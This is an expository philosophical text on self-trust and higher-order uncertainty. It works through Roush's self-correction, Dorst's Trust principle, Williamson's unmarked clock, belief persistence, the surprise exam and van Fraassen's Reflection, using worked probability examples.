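The correction can also raise confidence. If witnesses with a credence of 0.6 turned out to be right 65 per cent of the time, such a witness should become slightly more confident. What she saw still matters, because it determines which figure applies to her. If she is unsure how reliable she is, she can take an average, so equal credence in 60 and 80 per cent would also lead her to 0.7.

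The same rule applies to other people. If Alice has a credence of 0.9 in a claim, and Roush thinks the claim has a 0.5 probability of being true when Alice is that confident, Roush should adopt a credence of 0.5, provided she has no other relevant information. She calls this the "Reverse Golden Rule" because it requires people to treat themselves as they would treat others. Like Christensen, she thinks a person's own credences have no special authority as evidence.

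After lowering her credence from 0.95 to 0.7, the witness should not look up how often witnesses with a credence of 0.7 are right and correct herself again. That figure describes people who reached 0.7 by looking at a suspect, whereas she reached it by correcting for overconfidence. Under restricted SR, she should keep her corrected credence if she has no new information about it. This matters to Roush because she wants to distinguish sensible self-correction from chronic self-doubt, which psychologists associate with indecision, anxiety and mood swings.

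The right figure is hard to find in practice, because the witness might have seen John in better light than most people in the research, or been more frightened. Roush intends the estimate to take into account everything the witness knows about how she formed her belief, and acknowledges in her encyclopedia entry that nobody could gather enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of the estimate.

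#### Is the doubt itself coherent?

Roush claims that the witness can be coherent before she corrects herself. She can have a credence of 0.95 in *J*, be almost sure that she has this credence, and be confident that the objective probability of *J* is only 0.7. The axioms of probability do not connect credences with objective probabilities, so this state violates only the Principal Principle. Roush needs the state to be coherent because, as she points out, an agent normally cannot conditionalize on an incoherent condition.

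But conditionalization lowers the witness's credence in *J* to 0.7 only if her credence in *J*, conditional on the news about her reliability, was already 0.7. If it was, and she was also 90 per cent confident that the news was true, then by the same arithmetic as in the sunny walk example, coherence requires her credence in *J* to be between 0.63 and 0.73, which rules out 0.95. So if she satisfies Cal, as she must for the correction to work, she cannot coherently remain in the state of self-doubt that Roush describes.

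She can still correct herself if the research surprises her. Suppose that before reading it she had a credence of only 0.02 that witnesses like her are right 70 per cent of the time. She can then coherently have any credence in *J* from 0.014 to 0.994, including 0.95. When she reads the research, she conditionalizes and her credence in *J* becomes 0.7. She now believes that her earlier credence of 0.95 was too high, just as the woman who learned that her meeting was not at three could accept that she had been wrong, but at no point is she confident that her present credence is too high.

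Her reason for revising is a conditional credence that she had all along. The man with the failing memory could likewise have already had a credence of 0.90 that the student was called Sarah, on the supposition that his memory was getting worse. Learning that it is getting worse would then give him a reason to move to 0.90. Egan and Elga can therefore avoid the trilemma without letting him think badly of his current credence.

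## Self-trust for agents unsure what their credences are or should be

A coherent agent with perfect knowledge of its own credences automatically satisfies synchronic reflection. Christensen and Roush doubt that rational agents need such knowledge, and self-trust is harder to state without it. An agent has higher-order uncertainty if it is unsure what its credences are or what they ought to be. Possible-worlds models can represent this uncertainty if each world has a credence function. An agent unsure which world it is in may then also be unsure which function is its own.

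Suppose the traveller's only evidence about her train is a smudged timetable, which looks a little more like "9.00" if 9.00 is the printed time. The numbers below come from a model in *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021).

| World | Leaves at nine? | Credence there in *a* | Credence there in *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | yes | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| *b* | no | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In *a*, her credence in a nine o'clock departure is 0.7. Her credence that this credence is 0.7 is also 0.7, because it has that value only in *a*. She has a credence of 0.3 that it is 0.4 instead.

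The table can be read in two ways, and the mathematics is the same for both. The functions may be the credences she actually has, in which case she is unsure how confident she is, like Roush's employers with implicit bias. Or they may be the credences her evidence supports, and then she may know exactly how confident she is and still wonder whether she has judged the smudge correctly. *Deference Done Right* lists one's own current credences and evidential probabilities as separate experts to whom one might defer.

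Dorst argues in *Evidence* that anyone who takes disagreement seriously must sometimes be unsure what the evidence supports. Suppose two people compare two spoons, and one is confident that the top spoon is longer. She then learns that her colleague, who has the same evidence and is just as good a judge, is less confident. If she had been certain that the evidence supported her confidence, she would conclude that he had misjudged it, and she would learn nothing about the spoons from his opinion. So if she ought to become less confident, as most people think, she should not have been certain what the evidence supported.

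### Why full reflection leaves no room for doubt

Let *P* be the credence function of the actual world, whichever function that is, and let *π* be a particular function whose values are known. Full reflection requires that, for every proposition *q*,

*P*(*q* | *P* = *π*) = *π*(*q*).

Let *q* be the proposition that *P* = *π*. The left side is then 1, since anything is certain on the supposition that it is true. So *π*(*P* = *π*) must also be 1 for every function *π* the agent considers possible, which means that each such function leaves no doubt about which function is the right one. This requirement rules out the traveller's functions. On the supposition that her function is the one in *a*, she is certain that she is in *a*, but that function gives *a* only 0.7.

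An agent that satisfies full reflection must therefore be certain that it has no higher-order uncertainty, though it could be wrong about this.

Dorst (2016), in a draft of *Evidence*, uses a 1997 theorem by Dov Samet to show that synchronic reflection has the same effect, although it seems weaker because it supposes the value of only one credence at a time. If the principle holds for every proposition in every world of a finite model, the agent must be certain that it knows its credences. This is close to the converse of the earlier result that perfect self-knowledge is enough for synchronic reflection.

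### New Reflection

According to Adam Elga, synchronic reflection fails because an agent with higher-order uncertainty learns something when it finds out what its credence function is, and what it learns can change what it should think. Dorst illustrates this with three engineers who have the same evidence about whether a plane is safe. Lois's credence is 0.5 and Hiedi's is 0.9. Mil suspects that the controls do not handle smoothly, but her respect for Hiedi's judgement raises her credence to 0.7. Suppose Mil then learns that the evidence supported a credence of exactly 0.7. Then Hiedi was wrong, so Mil no longer has a reason to defer to her, and Mil's credence should drop to 0.6. Synchronic reflection would keep it at 0.7.

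Elga's principle, New Reflection, gives *π* the same information before deferring to it:

*P*(*q* | *P* = *π*) = *π*(*q* | *P* = *π*).

If *q* is again the proposition that *P* = *π*, both sides are 1, so the earlier proof no longer excludes higher-order uncertainty.

New Reflection is a very weak requirement, however. In many models every world has a different function, so *P* = *π* is true in only one world. Supposing that *P* = *π* then leaves only that world, so both sides are 1 if *q* is true there and 0 if it is false. The principle therefore holds however badly the functions match the facts, as long as no function rules out its own world.

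### Trust

Dorst's alternative concerns thresholds instead of exact values. In its simple form, Trust requires that, for every *q* and every number *t*,

*P*(*q* | *P*(*q*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

If the traveller supposes that her evidence supports a credence of at least 0.7 in a nine o'clock departure, her credence in it on that supposition should be at least 0.7. It is, because the supposition puts her in *a*, where the train leaves at nine, so her credence becomes 1. Reflection fails here because it would require a credence of exactly 0.7.

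Dorst's argument for thresholds is that if the right credence in *q* tends to be higher when *q* is true, then learning that it is at least *t* cannot be evidence against *q*. But learning its exact value can be, because the value may be lower than one expected, as it was for Mil.

Applying Trust to the negation of *q* gives the reverse requirement, *P*(*q* | *P*(*q*) ≤ *t*) ≤ *t*. Together, the two requirements do not entail reflection. In *a*, the traveller's credence in a nine o'clock departure is 1 if she supposes that the right credence is at least 0.6, and 0.7 if she supposes that it is at most 0.8. Both credences meet the requirements. But if she supposes that the right credence is between 0.6 and 0.8, her credence is 1, which is outside that range.

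The full principle extends this to what the agent thinks on learning any further proposition *r*:

*P*(*q* | *r* and *P*(*q* | *r*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

Trust permits a great deal of higher-order uncertainty. Dorst proves that, for any finite list of possible credences in a proposition, an agent can satisfy Trust while being almost evenly divided about which of them is right. But Trust also requires that if her credence is at least *s* that she should have a credence of at least *t* in *q*, then her credence in *q* must be at least *s* × *t*. For example, someone who is 90 per cent confident that she should be at least 90 per cent confident of rain must be at least 81 per cent confident of it. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.1 can have a credence of at most 1/9 that her credence in rain should be 0.9 or more.

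Trust also rules out something similar to Moorean belief. Suppose the traveller has a credence of at least 0.7 in "the train leaves at nine, but I should be less than 70 per cent confident that it does". Her credence that the train leaves at nine, given that she should be less than 70 per cent confident that it does, would then also be at least 0.7, which Trust forbids.

When *t* is 1, Trust makes the agent certain that if it is certain of *q*, then *q* is true. If belief means certainty, this is the self-trust principle. Trust also implies positive introspection for certainty. Suppose an agent is certain of *q* but thinks it might not be certain of *q*. It would still be certain of *q* on the supposition that its credence in *q* is below 1, which violates the reverse requirement.

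### The unmarked clock

Williamson's unmarked clock shows how much these principles differ. In the version Dorst uses, the clock has one hand, which can point to any of twelve positions. The viewer glimpses the clock and can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If the hand is at position *i*, her glimpse supports equal credence in *i* − 1, *i* and *i* + 1.

Let *q* be "the hand is at 1 or 3".

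| Actual position | Positions left open | Credence in *q* | Is *q* true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11, 12, 1 | 1/3 | no |
| 1 | 12, 1, 2 | 1/3 | yes |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | no |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1/3 | yes |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 1/3 | no |
| 5 to 11 | none that make *q* true | 0 | no |

Her credence in *q* is 2/3 only when the hand is at 2, where *q* is false. So if she supposes that it is 2/3, she must conclude that *q* is false:

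*P*(*q* | *P*(*q*) = 2/3) = 0.

Reflection requires 2/3 here, and Trust requires at least 2/3, so both fail. New Reflection holds automatically, because every position has a different function.

For the same reason, if the viewer is uncertain where the hand is, she must also be uncertain about her function. Only position 2 supports equal credence in 1, 2 and 3, so if she knew that this was her function, she would know that the hand was at 2. If the functions represent the credences that her glimpse supports, she may know that she has these credences, but she cannot be sure that they are the right ones.

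She can rightly trust all her outright beliefs, even though she cannot trust her credences. Suppose she believes exactly what is true at every position she leaves open. Wherever the hand points, its actual position is one of these, so she has no false beliefs. She is also certain of this, so she satisfies B(B*q* → *q*) for every *q*.

Her lack of positive introspection might explain the problem in this case, but the problem can also arise when introspection is perfect. When the hand is at 2, she believes that it is between 1 and 3, but she would not believe this if it were at 1 or 3, so she gives a credence of only 1/3 to having the belief. In Dorst's example with perfect introspection, Sybil and Phan have the same evidence and know that exactly one of them, the diligent one, has judged it correctly. Each is 90 per cent confident that the other is the diligent one. So whichever of them is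 diligent, the evidence supports a credence of 0.9 that the other one is.

Whether Sybil or Phan is the diligent one, the evidence leaves both possibilities open. Every outright belief it supports is therefore true, and positive and negative introspection hold for such beliefs, as does New Reflection. But the evidence always strongly favours the wrong person, and Sybil and Phan can work this out.

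The clock viewer can discover the same thing about whether the hand is at an odd position. Both neighbours of an odd position are even, and vice versa, so she always gives a credence of 2/3 to the wrong answer. Egan and Elga's limit on how badly one can think of one's own opinions does not apply to her, because their proof assumes that she knows her credences.

Suppose the hand is at 2, so her credence in "odd" is 2/3. Given her own credences, she should expect the following Brier penalties.

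| Option | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| A credence of 2/3 in "odd" | 2/9 (about 0.22) |
| A credence of 1/2 in "odd" | 1/4 (0.25) |
| Whatever credence in "odd" her glimpse supports | 4/9 (about 0.44) |

The first and third options are the same credence, but she doesn't know this. She thinks 2/3 is the best number to choose, and that "whatever my glimpse supports" is a worse policy than having no opinion either way.

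### Deciding by one's credences

The table suggests testing trust by whether the agent would be willing to base decisions on the credences in question. Dorst takes this test from I. J. Good's 1967 argument that free evidence is always worth using. His requirement, which he calls Value, is that whatever options the agent has, she should expect choosing by the credences her evidence supports to be at least as good as taking any particular option.

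The clock viewer fails it. Suppose she can take a bet that wins £1 if the hand is at an odd position and loses £1 otherwise, take the opposite bet, or not bet. The bet her credences favour always loses. She knows this, so she would rather not bet than choose by her credences.

Dorst distinguishes this case from those in which someone is punished for being rational. If a villain threatened to empty a person's bank account if she was rational, she would know that being rational would make her poorer, but the villain would do the damage whatever she went on to choose. Nobody punishes the viewer for being rational. Her options are all worth what they would otherwise be worth, and being rational leads her to choose a bad one.

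Dorst uses Value to argue that Trust is neither too strong nor too weak. If Value fails, the agent would rather make some choice without consulting her evidence, so she does not treat it as a guide. Treating it as a guide seems to require only that there be no such choice, which Value guarantees. He proves that Value implies Trust, and that the two are equivalent in models, such as the clock, where all the functions come from conditionalizing the same initial credences on different evidence.

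In these models, Trust amounts to three conditions on the worlds the agent considers possible. We can state these conditions in terms of rows, as in the traveller's first table.

- Each of these worlds is in its own row, which is the condition for self-trust.
- If one world is in another's row, everything in its own row is in that row too, which gives positive introspection.
- The rows of any two of these worlds either have no world in common, or one contains the other.

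The clock meets only the first condition, which is why the viewer's outright beliefs are trustworthy and her credences are not.

#### Total Trust

Dorst conjectured that Trust and Value are equivalent in all finite models, but Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample by computer. It has three possible worlds, and in it someone defers to an expert whose credences she does not know.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected value of the gamble |
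|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gamble pays | £29 | −£3 | −£13 | |
| Her credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −£0.26 |
| The expert's, in world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | £6.90 |
| The expert's, in world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | £0.30 |
| The expert's, in world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | £0.60 |

She satisfies Trust towards the expert. But the expert would accept the gamble in every world, and she expects it to lose money, so she would rather decide for herself.

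Trust misses this because it covers only credences in propositions, and the gamble depends on an estimate of a quantity. Let *E*(*X*) be the expected value of a quantity *X* according to *P*. Total Trust requires that, for every *X* and *t*,

*E*(*X* | *E*(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

When someone defers to another person, the outer *E* is her own estimate and the inner *E* is the expert's. Trust follows as a special case, because one can treat a proposition as a quantity that is 1 if true and 0 if false.

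Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is equivalent to Value. For one half of the proof, suppose Total Trust fails because an agent expects *X* to be worth only £8 given that the expert's estimate of it is at least £10. Now she can have either *X* or a fixed sum just below £10, and can let the expert choose for her. He takes *X* whenever his estimate is £10 or more, and she expects it to be worth about £2 less than the fixed sum in those cases. By her own estimate, she would do better to take the fixed sum every time than to let him choose.

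Benjamin Levinstein proved in 2019 that someone satisfies the simple form of Trust about *q* exactly when she expects the expert's credence in *q* to be at least as accurate as her own on every measure in a standard class, which includes the Brier score. Total Trust corresponds to the same expectation about estimates of quantities. So preferring to decide by someone's opinions is equivalent to expecting them to be at least as accurate as one's own, provided that accuracy is assessed for more than single propositions.

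### Can the clock viewer be rational?

Everyone in this debate agrees that the viewer's credences would mislead her about "odd", but they disagree about whether a rational person could be in her position. Dorst thinks the example shows that the description of her evidence must be wrong, because a theory that allows such a case cannot explain why anybody should conform to the evidence. He counts Williamson and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio among those who draw the opposite conclusion. They hold that a person can rationally be confident of something while also being confident that her evidence does not support it. They would accept that Value fails for the viewer and deny that rationality guarantees Value.

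Williamson's *Very Improbable Knowing* (2013) gives a general argument for this possibility. Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what she knows, so everything she knows has probability 1 on her evidence. When the hand is at 2, the viewer knows that it is somewhere from 1 to 3. She would not know this if the hand were at 1 or 3, so the probability on her evidence that she knows it is only 1/3. With a finer scale and a glimpse accurate to within ten positions, this probability would be 1/21. Williamson proves that it can be arbitrarily close to zero, and that a person can even know that it is this low.

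His case against positive introspection is strong if we accept his account of evidence. The viewer can never distinguish one position from the next, so she always leaves both neighbours open. Under positive introspection, she would then have to leave open their neighbours as well, and so on round the clock, so she could never rule out any position. But when the hand is at 2, one look seems enough to rule out 8. Since Trust implies positive introspection for certainty, we would have to reject Trust too.

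A defender of Trust can reply that a glimpse should not make the viewer *certain* that the hand is not at 8. Suppose it supports a credence of 0.45 in the actual position and 0.05 in each of the other eleven. Her credence in "1 or 3" is then 0.5 when the hand is at 1 or 3, and 0.1 when it is anywhere else. This viewer satisfies even Total Trust, although she is unsure where the hand is and what her evidence supports. Her estimate of any quantity is 0.4 times its actual value plus 0.6 times its average over the whole clock, so a higher estimate always goes with a higher actual value. The model is crude, since a real viewer would confuse 2 with 3 more often than with 8, but it shows that a viewer can satisfy Trust without perfect eyesight.

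Williamson cannot adopt this model while holding that the viewer knows the hand is not at 8, because on his view her evidence would then give 8 a probability of zero. Dorst argues that if knowledge is what one should be certain of, Trust implies that anyone in a position to know something is also in a position to know that she knows it. He would rather accept this than give up Trust.

#### Two paintings

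Another objection, which Dorst attributes to Nilanjan Das and Williamson, does not challenge positive introspection. Suppose that someone looking at a genuine painting can tell it is genuine, but someone looking at a fake cannot tell whether it is genuine or fake. A visitor looks at two unrelated paintings, and the four combinations of genuine and fake were equally likely beforehand.

| Actually genuine | Possibilities left open | Credence that both are genuine |
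|---|---|---|
| both | both | 1 |
| only the first | only the first, both | 1/2 |
| only the second | only the second, both | 1/2 |
| neither | all four | 1/4 |

Every possibility is in its own row and positive introspection holds, but Trust fails for a visitor looking at two fakes. If she supposes that her evidence supports a credence of at least 1/2 that both are genuine, three equally likely possibilities remain, and both are genuine in only one of them. Her conditional credence that both are genuine is therefore 1/3, below the 1/2 that Trust requires. Trust fails because the second and third rows share a possibility although neither contains the other.

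Dorst replies that the model is inconsistent about conditionals. When only the first painting is genuine, the visitor is certain that if just one is genuine, it is the first. She also leaves open that both are genuine, so this conditional must be true in that case too. By the same reasoning from the third row, it must be true when both are genuine that if just one is genuine, it is the second, which conflicts with the first conditional. Dorst proposes dividing the case where both are genuine according to which painting the visitor's evidence supports more robustly, and this restores Trust.

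The reply assumes that such conditionals are true or false in each possible world, which many philosophers deny. It also makes Trust depend on fine details of the visitor's evidence, even though the original description of the two paintings seemed complete.

#### Random and systematic error

Christensen and Elga used the unmarked clock to argue against reflection. In *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, McCutcheon (2018) argues that their criticisms fail because an ideal agent is subject to random but not systematic error. The viewer's opinion about "odd" does look like a systematic error, since it leans the wrong way at every position. An agent who knew an instrument had such a bias would correct for it.

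The viewer can correct this one, however, only if she knows which way she leans. If the functions in the model are the credences she actually has, she could find out, for example by noticing which bet she is inclined to accept. If she was inclined to bet on "odd", she could conclude that the hand was at an even position. If the functions are instead the credences her glimpse supports, noticing her own inclination is not enough, because she may have misjudged what it supports.

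## How trust extends to one's later beliefs

A person can be sure of her present beliefs and still doubt the ones she will have later. Trust in one's later beliefs is the principle

B₀(B₁*p* → *p*),

where B₀ stands for belief now and B₁ for belief at some later time. Self-trust now does not imply it. Suppose a friend who knows the local language tells the traveller that her return train leaves at six. Tomorrow, short of sleep, she will read the station timetable for herself, and she expects to misread it and conclude that the train leaves at some other time. Let *s* be "the return train leaves at six".

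| World | *s* | Worlds compatible with her beliefs today | Worlds compatible with her beliefs tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (actual) | true | *x* | *y* |
| *y* | false | *x* | *y* |

She has self-trust on both days, because the one world she considers possible on each day is in its own row for that day. But in *x*, the only world she considers possible today, she will believe tomorrow that the train does not leave at six, and she will be wrong. She would trust tomorrow's beliefs only if every world she considers possible today were compatible with what she will believe in that world tomorrow.

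Expecting to trust herself tomorrow does not give her a reason to trust her later belief now. She knows that once she has read the timetable, she will be sure she has read it correctly, but people who misread timetables are usually sure of that too.

### Expecting to believe something

If an agent trusts its later beliefs, then by closure it already believes whatever it expects to believe:

B₀B₁*p* → B₀*p*.

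Binkley proposed this principle in 1968, as Spohn reports in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023). The traveller violates it because she believes today that the train leaves at six but expects to believe later that it does not.

Binkley's principle can hold without trust in later beliefs, just as veridical introspection, the corresponding principle for present beliefs, can hold without self-trust. But if an agent satisfies Binkley's principle and expects to have self-trust later, it also trusts its later beliefs. It believes that it will later believe B₁*p* → *p*, so by Binkley's principle it believes B₁*p* → *p* now, which is trust in its later beliefs. The traveller example shows that expecting to have self-trust later is not enough by itself.

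In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) defends a requirement closely related to this principle, using the example of an old-fashioned weather forecaster who has beliefs but no degrees of belief. Suppose the forecaster leaves open rain, snow and frost. He has a policy for changing his opinion in response to what he observes, and however he follows it, he will have ruled out snow within two days. If snow is in fact coming, his present opinion is true, but the policy will lead him to replace it with a false one whatever he observes. Van Fraassen calls this a design flaw. The forecaster could reply that snow is impossible, but then he should rule it out today, which would remove the flaw.

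This is a good argument about policies that people choose for themselves, but the traveller has not chosen to misread timetables. It would be absurd for her to believe today that her friend was wrong about the train just because she predicts that she will misread a timetable.

### Expecting to keep one's beliefs

The converse principle, B₀*p* → B₀B₁*p*, requires an agent to expect to keep its present beliefs, which is different from trusting its later ones. A driver who has parked on level three may expect that by evening she will have forgotten this and have no opinion about where her car is. She does not expect to keep her belief, but she can still trust all her evening beliefs, since having no opinion is not a mistake.

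Battigalli and Bonanno (1997) prove in *The Logic of Belief Persistence* that the two principles together characterise an agent that changes its beliefs as little as its information allows. In their models, an agent has knowledge and beliefs at each time. Its knowledge is its information about the world, which is always true, and it knows what it does and does not know. It believes whatever it knows, its beliefs are consistent, and it knows what it believes. Change is minimal if, whenever new information is compatible with the agent's old beliefs, the worlds it then considers possible are exactly those it considered possible before that the information does not exclude.

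Consider the traveller on the way to her first train. She leaves open three possibilities:

1. The train leaves at nine and the platform is crowded.
2. The train leaves at nine and the platform is empty.
3. The train leaves later and the platform is empty.

She rules out everything else, including the possibility that the railway has cancelled the train. When she arrives, she will see whether the platform is crowded. The table compares three ways she might respond.

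| | Left open if the platform is crowded | Left open if it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal change | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Jumping to a conclusion | 1 | 3 |
| Losing a belief for no reason | 1 | 2, 3 and a cancelled train |

If the change in her beliefs will be minimal, the possibilities she might leave open later are, taken together, the ones she leaves open now. So she expects to believe exactly what she already believes.

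Suppose that seeing an empty platform would make her jump to the conclusion that the train does not leave at nine. Then, whichever way the platform looks, she will end up believing "the train leaves at nine if and only if the platform is crowded". She can foresee that she will believe this sentence, but she does not believe it now, because she leaves possibility 2 open. This violates B₀B₁*p* → B₀*p*. If an empty platform would instead make her wonder whether the train is cancelled, she violates the converse, because she now believes that the train is running but leaves open that she will stop believing this once she sees the platform.

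Battigalli and Bonanno prove that this pattern is general. Within their models, B₀B₁*p* → B₀*p* holds exactly when every new belief follows from the old beliefs and the new knowledge. The converse holds exactly when new knowledge that is compatible with the old beliefs leaves them all in place, as Preservation requires. When both principles hold and the new knowledge is compatible with the old beliefs, the later beliefs are exactly the logical consequences of that knowledge and those beliefs together. The one-step principles also imply the corresponding principles for any later date.

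The result needs introspection because minimal change is about how beliefs respond to information, whereas the two principles mention only beliefs. *The Logic of Belief Persistency* gives the required conditions as negative introspection and "conscious" belief. An agent that knows what it believes must have the same beliefs in any two worlds that its information does not distinguish. The table could therefore list what the traveller considers possible for each appearance of the platform, regardless of when the train really leaves.

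Requiring an agent to keep each belief until it knows that belief to be false is too strong, as Battigalli and Bonanno show for a principle of this kind from Kraus and Lehmann. Suppose the traveller believes that the café is open and that the kiosk is open, and then learns that one of them is closed, but not which. She does not know that either belief is false, so she would have to keep both, although together they contradict what she has just learned.

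Minimal change does not guarantee trust if information can be false. Suppose the traveller's misreading of the return timetable counts as information. It contradicts what she believed, so she trivially meets the condition for minimal change. Yet she expects to believe something she now rejects. Battigalli and Bonanno use a two-world model with the same structure to show that their equivalence no longer characterises minimal change once the agent can receive false information. They also point out that minimal change loses its motivation for an agent that forgets what it once knew, like the driver.

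### The surprise examination

A teacher tells her class that there will be an exam one day next week and that it will come as a surprise. The students argue that it cannot be on Friday, because by Thursday evening they would expect it. With Friday excluded, the same reasoning excludes Thursday, and so on back to Monday. They conclude that there will be no exam. The teacher gives one on Wednesday, and it surprises them.

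The puzzle is easier to analyse if there is only one possible day. The teacher says, "There will be an exam tomorrow, and in the morning you will not believe that there will be." Let *e* be "there will be an exam tomorrow", and let B₁ stand for what a student believes in the morning before the exam. The announcement is then

*e* and ¬B₁*e*.

The student can consistently believe this sentence tonight, because its second half is about his beliefs tomorrow. If it were about his present beliefs, the sentence would be Moorean, and a consistent student with positive introspection could not believe it. He might, for example, expect to wake up thinking that the teacher was bluffing. In a model, he would consider only one world possible tonight, in which there is an exam, but in that world he would leave open in the morning that there is none. He even trusts the beliefs he will have in the morning,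 since he will still consider that world possible then.

The contradiction appears when he expects to keep what he believes:

1. He believes the announcement, so he believes *e*.
2. He expects to keep this belief, so he believes B₁*e*.
3. The second half of the announcement is ¬B₁*e*, so he believes that too.

He therefore cannot consistently believe the announcement and expect to believe *e* in the morning. If an agent of the kind that Battigalli and Bonanno describe changes its beliefs minimally, it always expects to keep them, so it cannot believe the announcement. Spohn reports that Binkley's principle was crucial to Binkley's own account of the paradox, but in the one-day case the converse principle produces the contradiction.

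With two possible days, the argument relies on the same expectation. On Sunday the student reasons that if there is no exam on Monday, he will expect one on Tuesday, so it will not be a surprise. This assumes that he will still believe the announcement on Monday evening. But if Monday passes without an exam, he will face the one-day announcement, which he cannot believe while expecting to keep his beliefs.

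The announcement can still be true even if the student cannot accept all of it. He may stop believing that there will be an exam, and then the teacher can make her announcement true by giving one. The students in the original story were wrong to infer that there would be no exam because they could not consistently expect a surprise one.

### Reflection

For degrees of belief, van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that a rational agent treats its later self as an expert. His principle, Reflection, requires that for every *A* and *n*,

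*p*₀(*A* | *p*₁(*A*) = *n*) = *n*,

whenever the agent gives the supposition some positive credence. Synchronic reflection is the special case in which the later time is now.

Suppose a woman is 50 per cent confident that she has an infection. Tomorrow she will take a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not she has it. Her credences today are as follows.

| | Positive result | Negative result |
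|---|---|---|
| Infected | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Not infected | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the result is positive, conditionalization will raise her credence that she is infected to 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If it is negative, her credence will fall to 0.2. So if she supposes today that her credence tomorrow will be 0.8, she is supposing that the result will be positive. Her credence today that she is infected, given a positive result, is already 0.8, as Reflection requires.

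She also cannot expect the test to raise or lower her credence on average. She thinks the two results are equally likely, so her expected credence tomorrow is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as her credence today. In general, if an agent satisfies Reflection and is sure to have some credence in *A* later, its present credence is the average of its possible later credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

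Reflection implies both that an agent trusts its later beliefs and that it expects to keep its current ones. Take belief to be a credence of 1, and suppose there are finitely many possible later credences. Under Reflection, the agent's current credence in *A* is the average of its possible later credences, weighted by how likely it considers each. If the agent is certain that it will be certain of *A*, this average is 1, so it is certain of *A* now. Conversely, if it is certain of *A* now, the average is 1, which is possible only if it is certain that it will remain certain. These two implications make up Battigalli and Bonanno's equivalence.

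As a result, Reflection rules out confidence in the teacher's announcement. Suppose the exam counts as a surprise if the student's credence tomorrow morning that there will be an exam is at most 0.1. Then his credence tonight that there will be an exam, on the supposition that his credence tomorrow will be that low, must also be at most 0.1. His credence tonight in "there will be an exam, and it will be a surprise" therefore can't exceed 0.1.

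#### The range of later opinions

Van Fraassen's 1995 paper starts from a weaker principle, General Reflection, which requires only that one's present opinion lie within the range of opinions one thinks one may later have. If the woman expects her credence to be either 0.2 or 0.8, General Reflection allows her any credence from 0.2 to 0.8 today. It also applies to people whose opinions are vague, such as someone who thinks only that rain is two or three times as likely as not.

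His argument concerns a professional forecaster. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of rain on the six o'clock news, but his own procedures guarantee that his morning forecast will be below 20 per cent, whatever data arrive overnight. Viewers normally treat the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one, and his procedures show that his 50 per cent is too high to be that estimate. No professional who noticed this could be content with it.

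Van Fraassen adds an argument about track records. In his example, a forecaster announces "rain" when his probability is above two thirds and "some chance of rain" when it is between one third and two thirds. For each of 100 days, he announces "rain" the evening before and "some chance of rain" that morning. If it rains on 66 or fewer of those days, his evening announcements are wrong more than a third of the time. If it rains on 67 or more, rain follows his morning announcements more than two thirds of the time. Either way, one set of forecasts has a poor record.

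General Reflection looks much weaker than Reflection. Suppose the woman will overreact to her test, moving to 0.95 on a positive result and to 0.05 on a negative one. Her present credence of 0.5 lies within this range, as General Reflection requires, and even equals the average. But she violates Reflection, because on the supposition that her credence tomorrow will be 0.95, her credence today is only 0.8.

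Van Fraassen shows that the gap closes if General Reflection covers her estimates of quantities as well as her credences, and if she will know her own credence tomorrow. Define a quantity that is

- 0.05 if tomorrow's credence is 0.95 and she is infected;
- −0.95 if tomorrow's credence is 0.95 and she is not infected;
- 0 if tomorrow's credence is anything else.

She is certain to estimate this quantity at zero tomorrow. If her credence is then 0.95, her estimate will be 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95, which is zero, and otherwise she will know that the quantity is zero. But her estimate today is 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.95, or −0.075, which is outside the range of her later estimates.

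The same construction works for any credence *n*. The quantity is 1 − *n* if *A* is true and −*n* if it is false, provided that tomorrow's credence is *n*, and otherwise it is zero. Since every later estimate of it is zero, General Reflection requires today's estimate to be zero too:

(1 − *n*) *p*₀(*A* and *p*₁(*A*) = *n*) − *n* *p*₀(¬*A* and *p*₁(*A*) = *n*) = 0.

Rearranging this gives *p*₀(*A* | *p*₁(*A*) = *n*) = *n*.

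### From conditionalization to Reflection

The woman satisfied Reflection because she expected to conditionalize on her test result. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) proves that an agent must satisfy Reflection under the following conditions.

- It knows its present credences, including its conditional ones.
- The propositions that might be its total new evidence, *E*₁ to *E*ₖ, form a partition, so exactly one of them is true.
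- It is certain that what it learns will be true.
- It is certain that it will conditionalize on what it learns.

The proof has three steps.

1. The agent is certain that its later credence in *A* will be *p*₀(*A* | *E*ᵢ), where *E*ᵢ is whichever evidence proposition is true.
2. It knows what these conditional credences are. So to suppose that its later credence will be *n* is to suppose that the true *E*ᵢ is one of those for which *p*₀(*A* | *E*ᵢ) = *n*.
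3. Its credence in *A* on each of those is *n*. Its credence in *A* on the supposition that one of them is true is a weighted average of these values, which is also *n*.

The last two conditions correspond to Battigalli and Bonanno's requirements for outright belief, that beliefs change minimally and that information is true. Without them, the conclusion can fail. Suppose the woman thinks that if the result is negative, there is a 10 per cent chance that she will misread it as positive, whether or not she is infected. Her credence tomorrow that she is infected will then be 0.8 if the result is positive or if she misreads a negative one. Today she gives the first case a credence of 0.5 and the second 0.05, which makes 0.55 in total. Her credence that she is in one of these cases and infected is 0.4 + 0.01, or 0.41. So on the supposition that tomorrow's credence will be 0.8, her credence today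 that she is infected is 0.41/0.55, or about 0.75, rather than 0.8.

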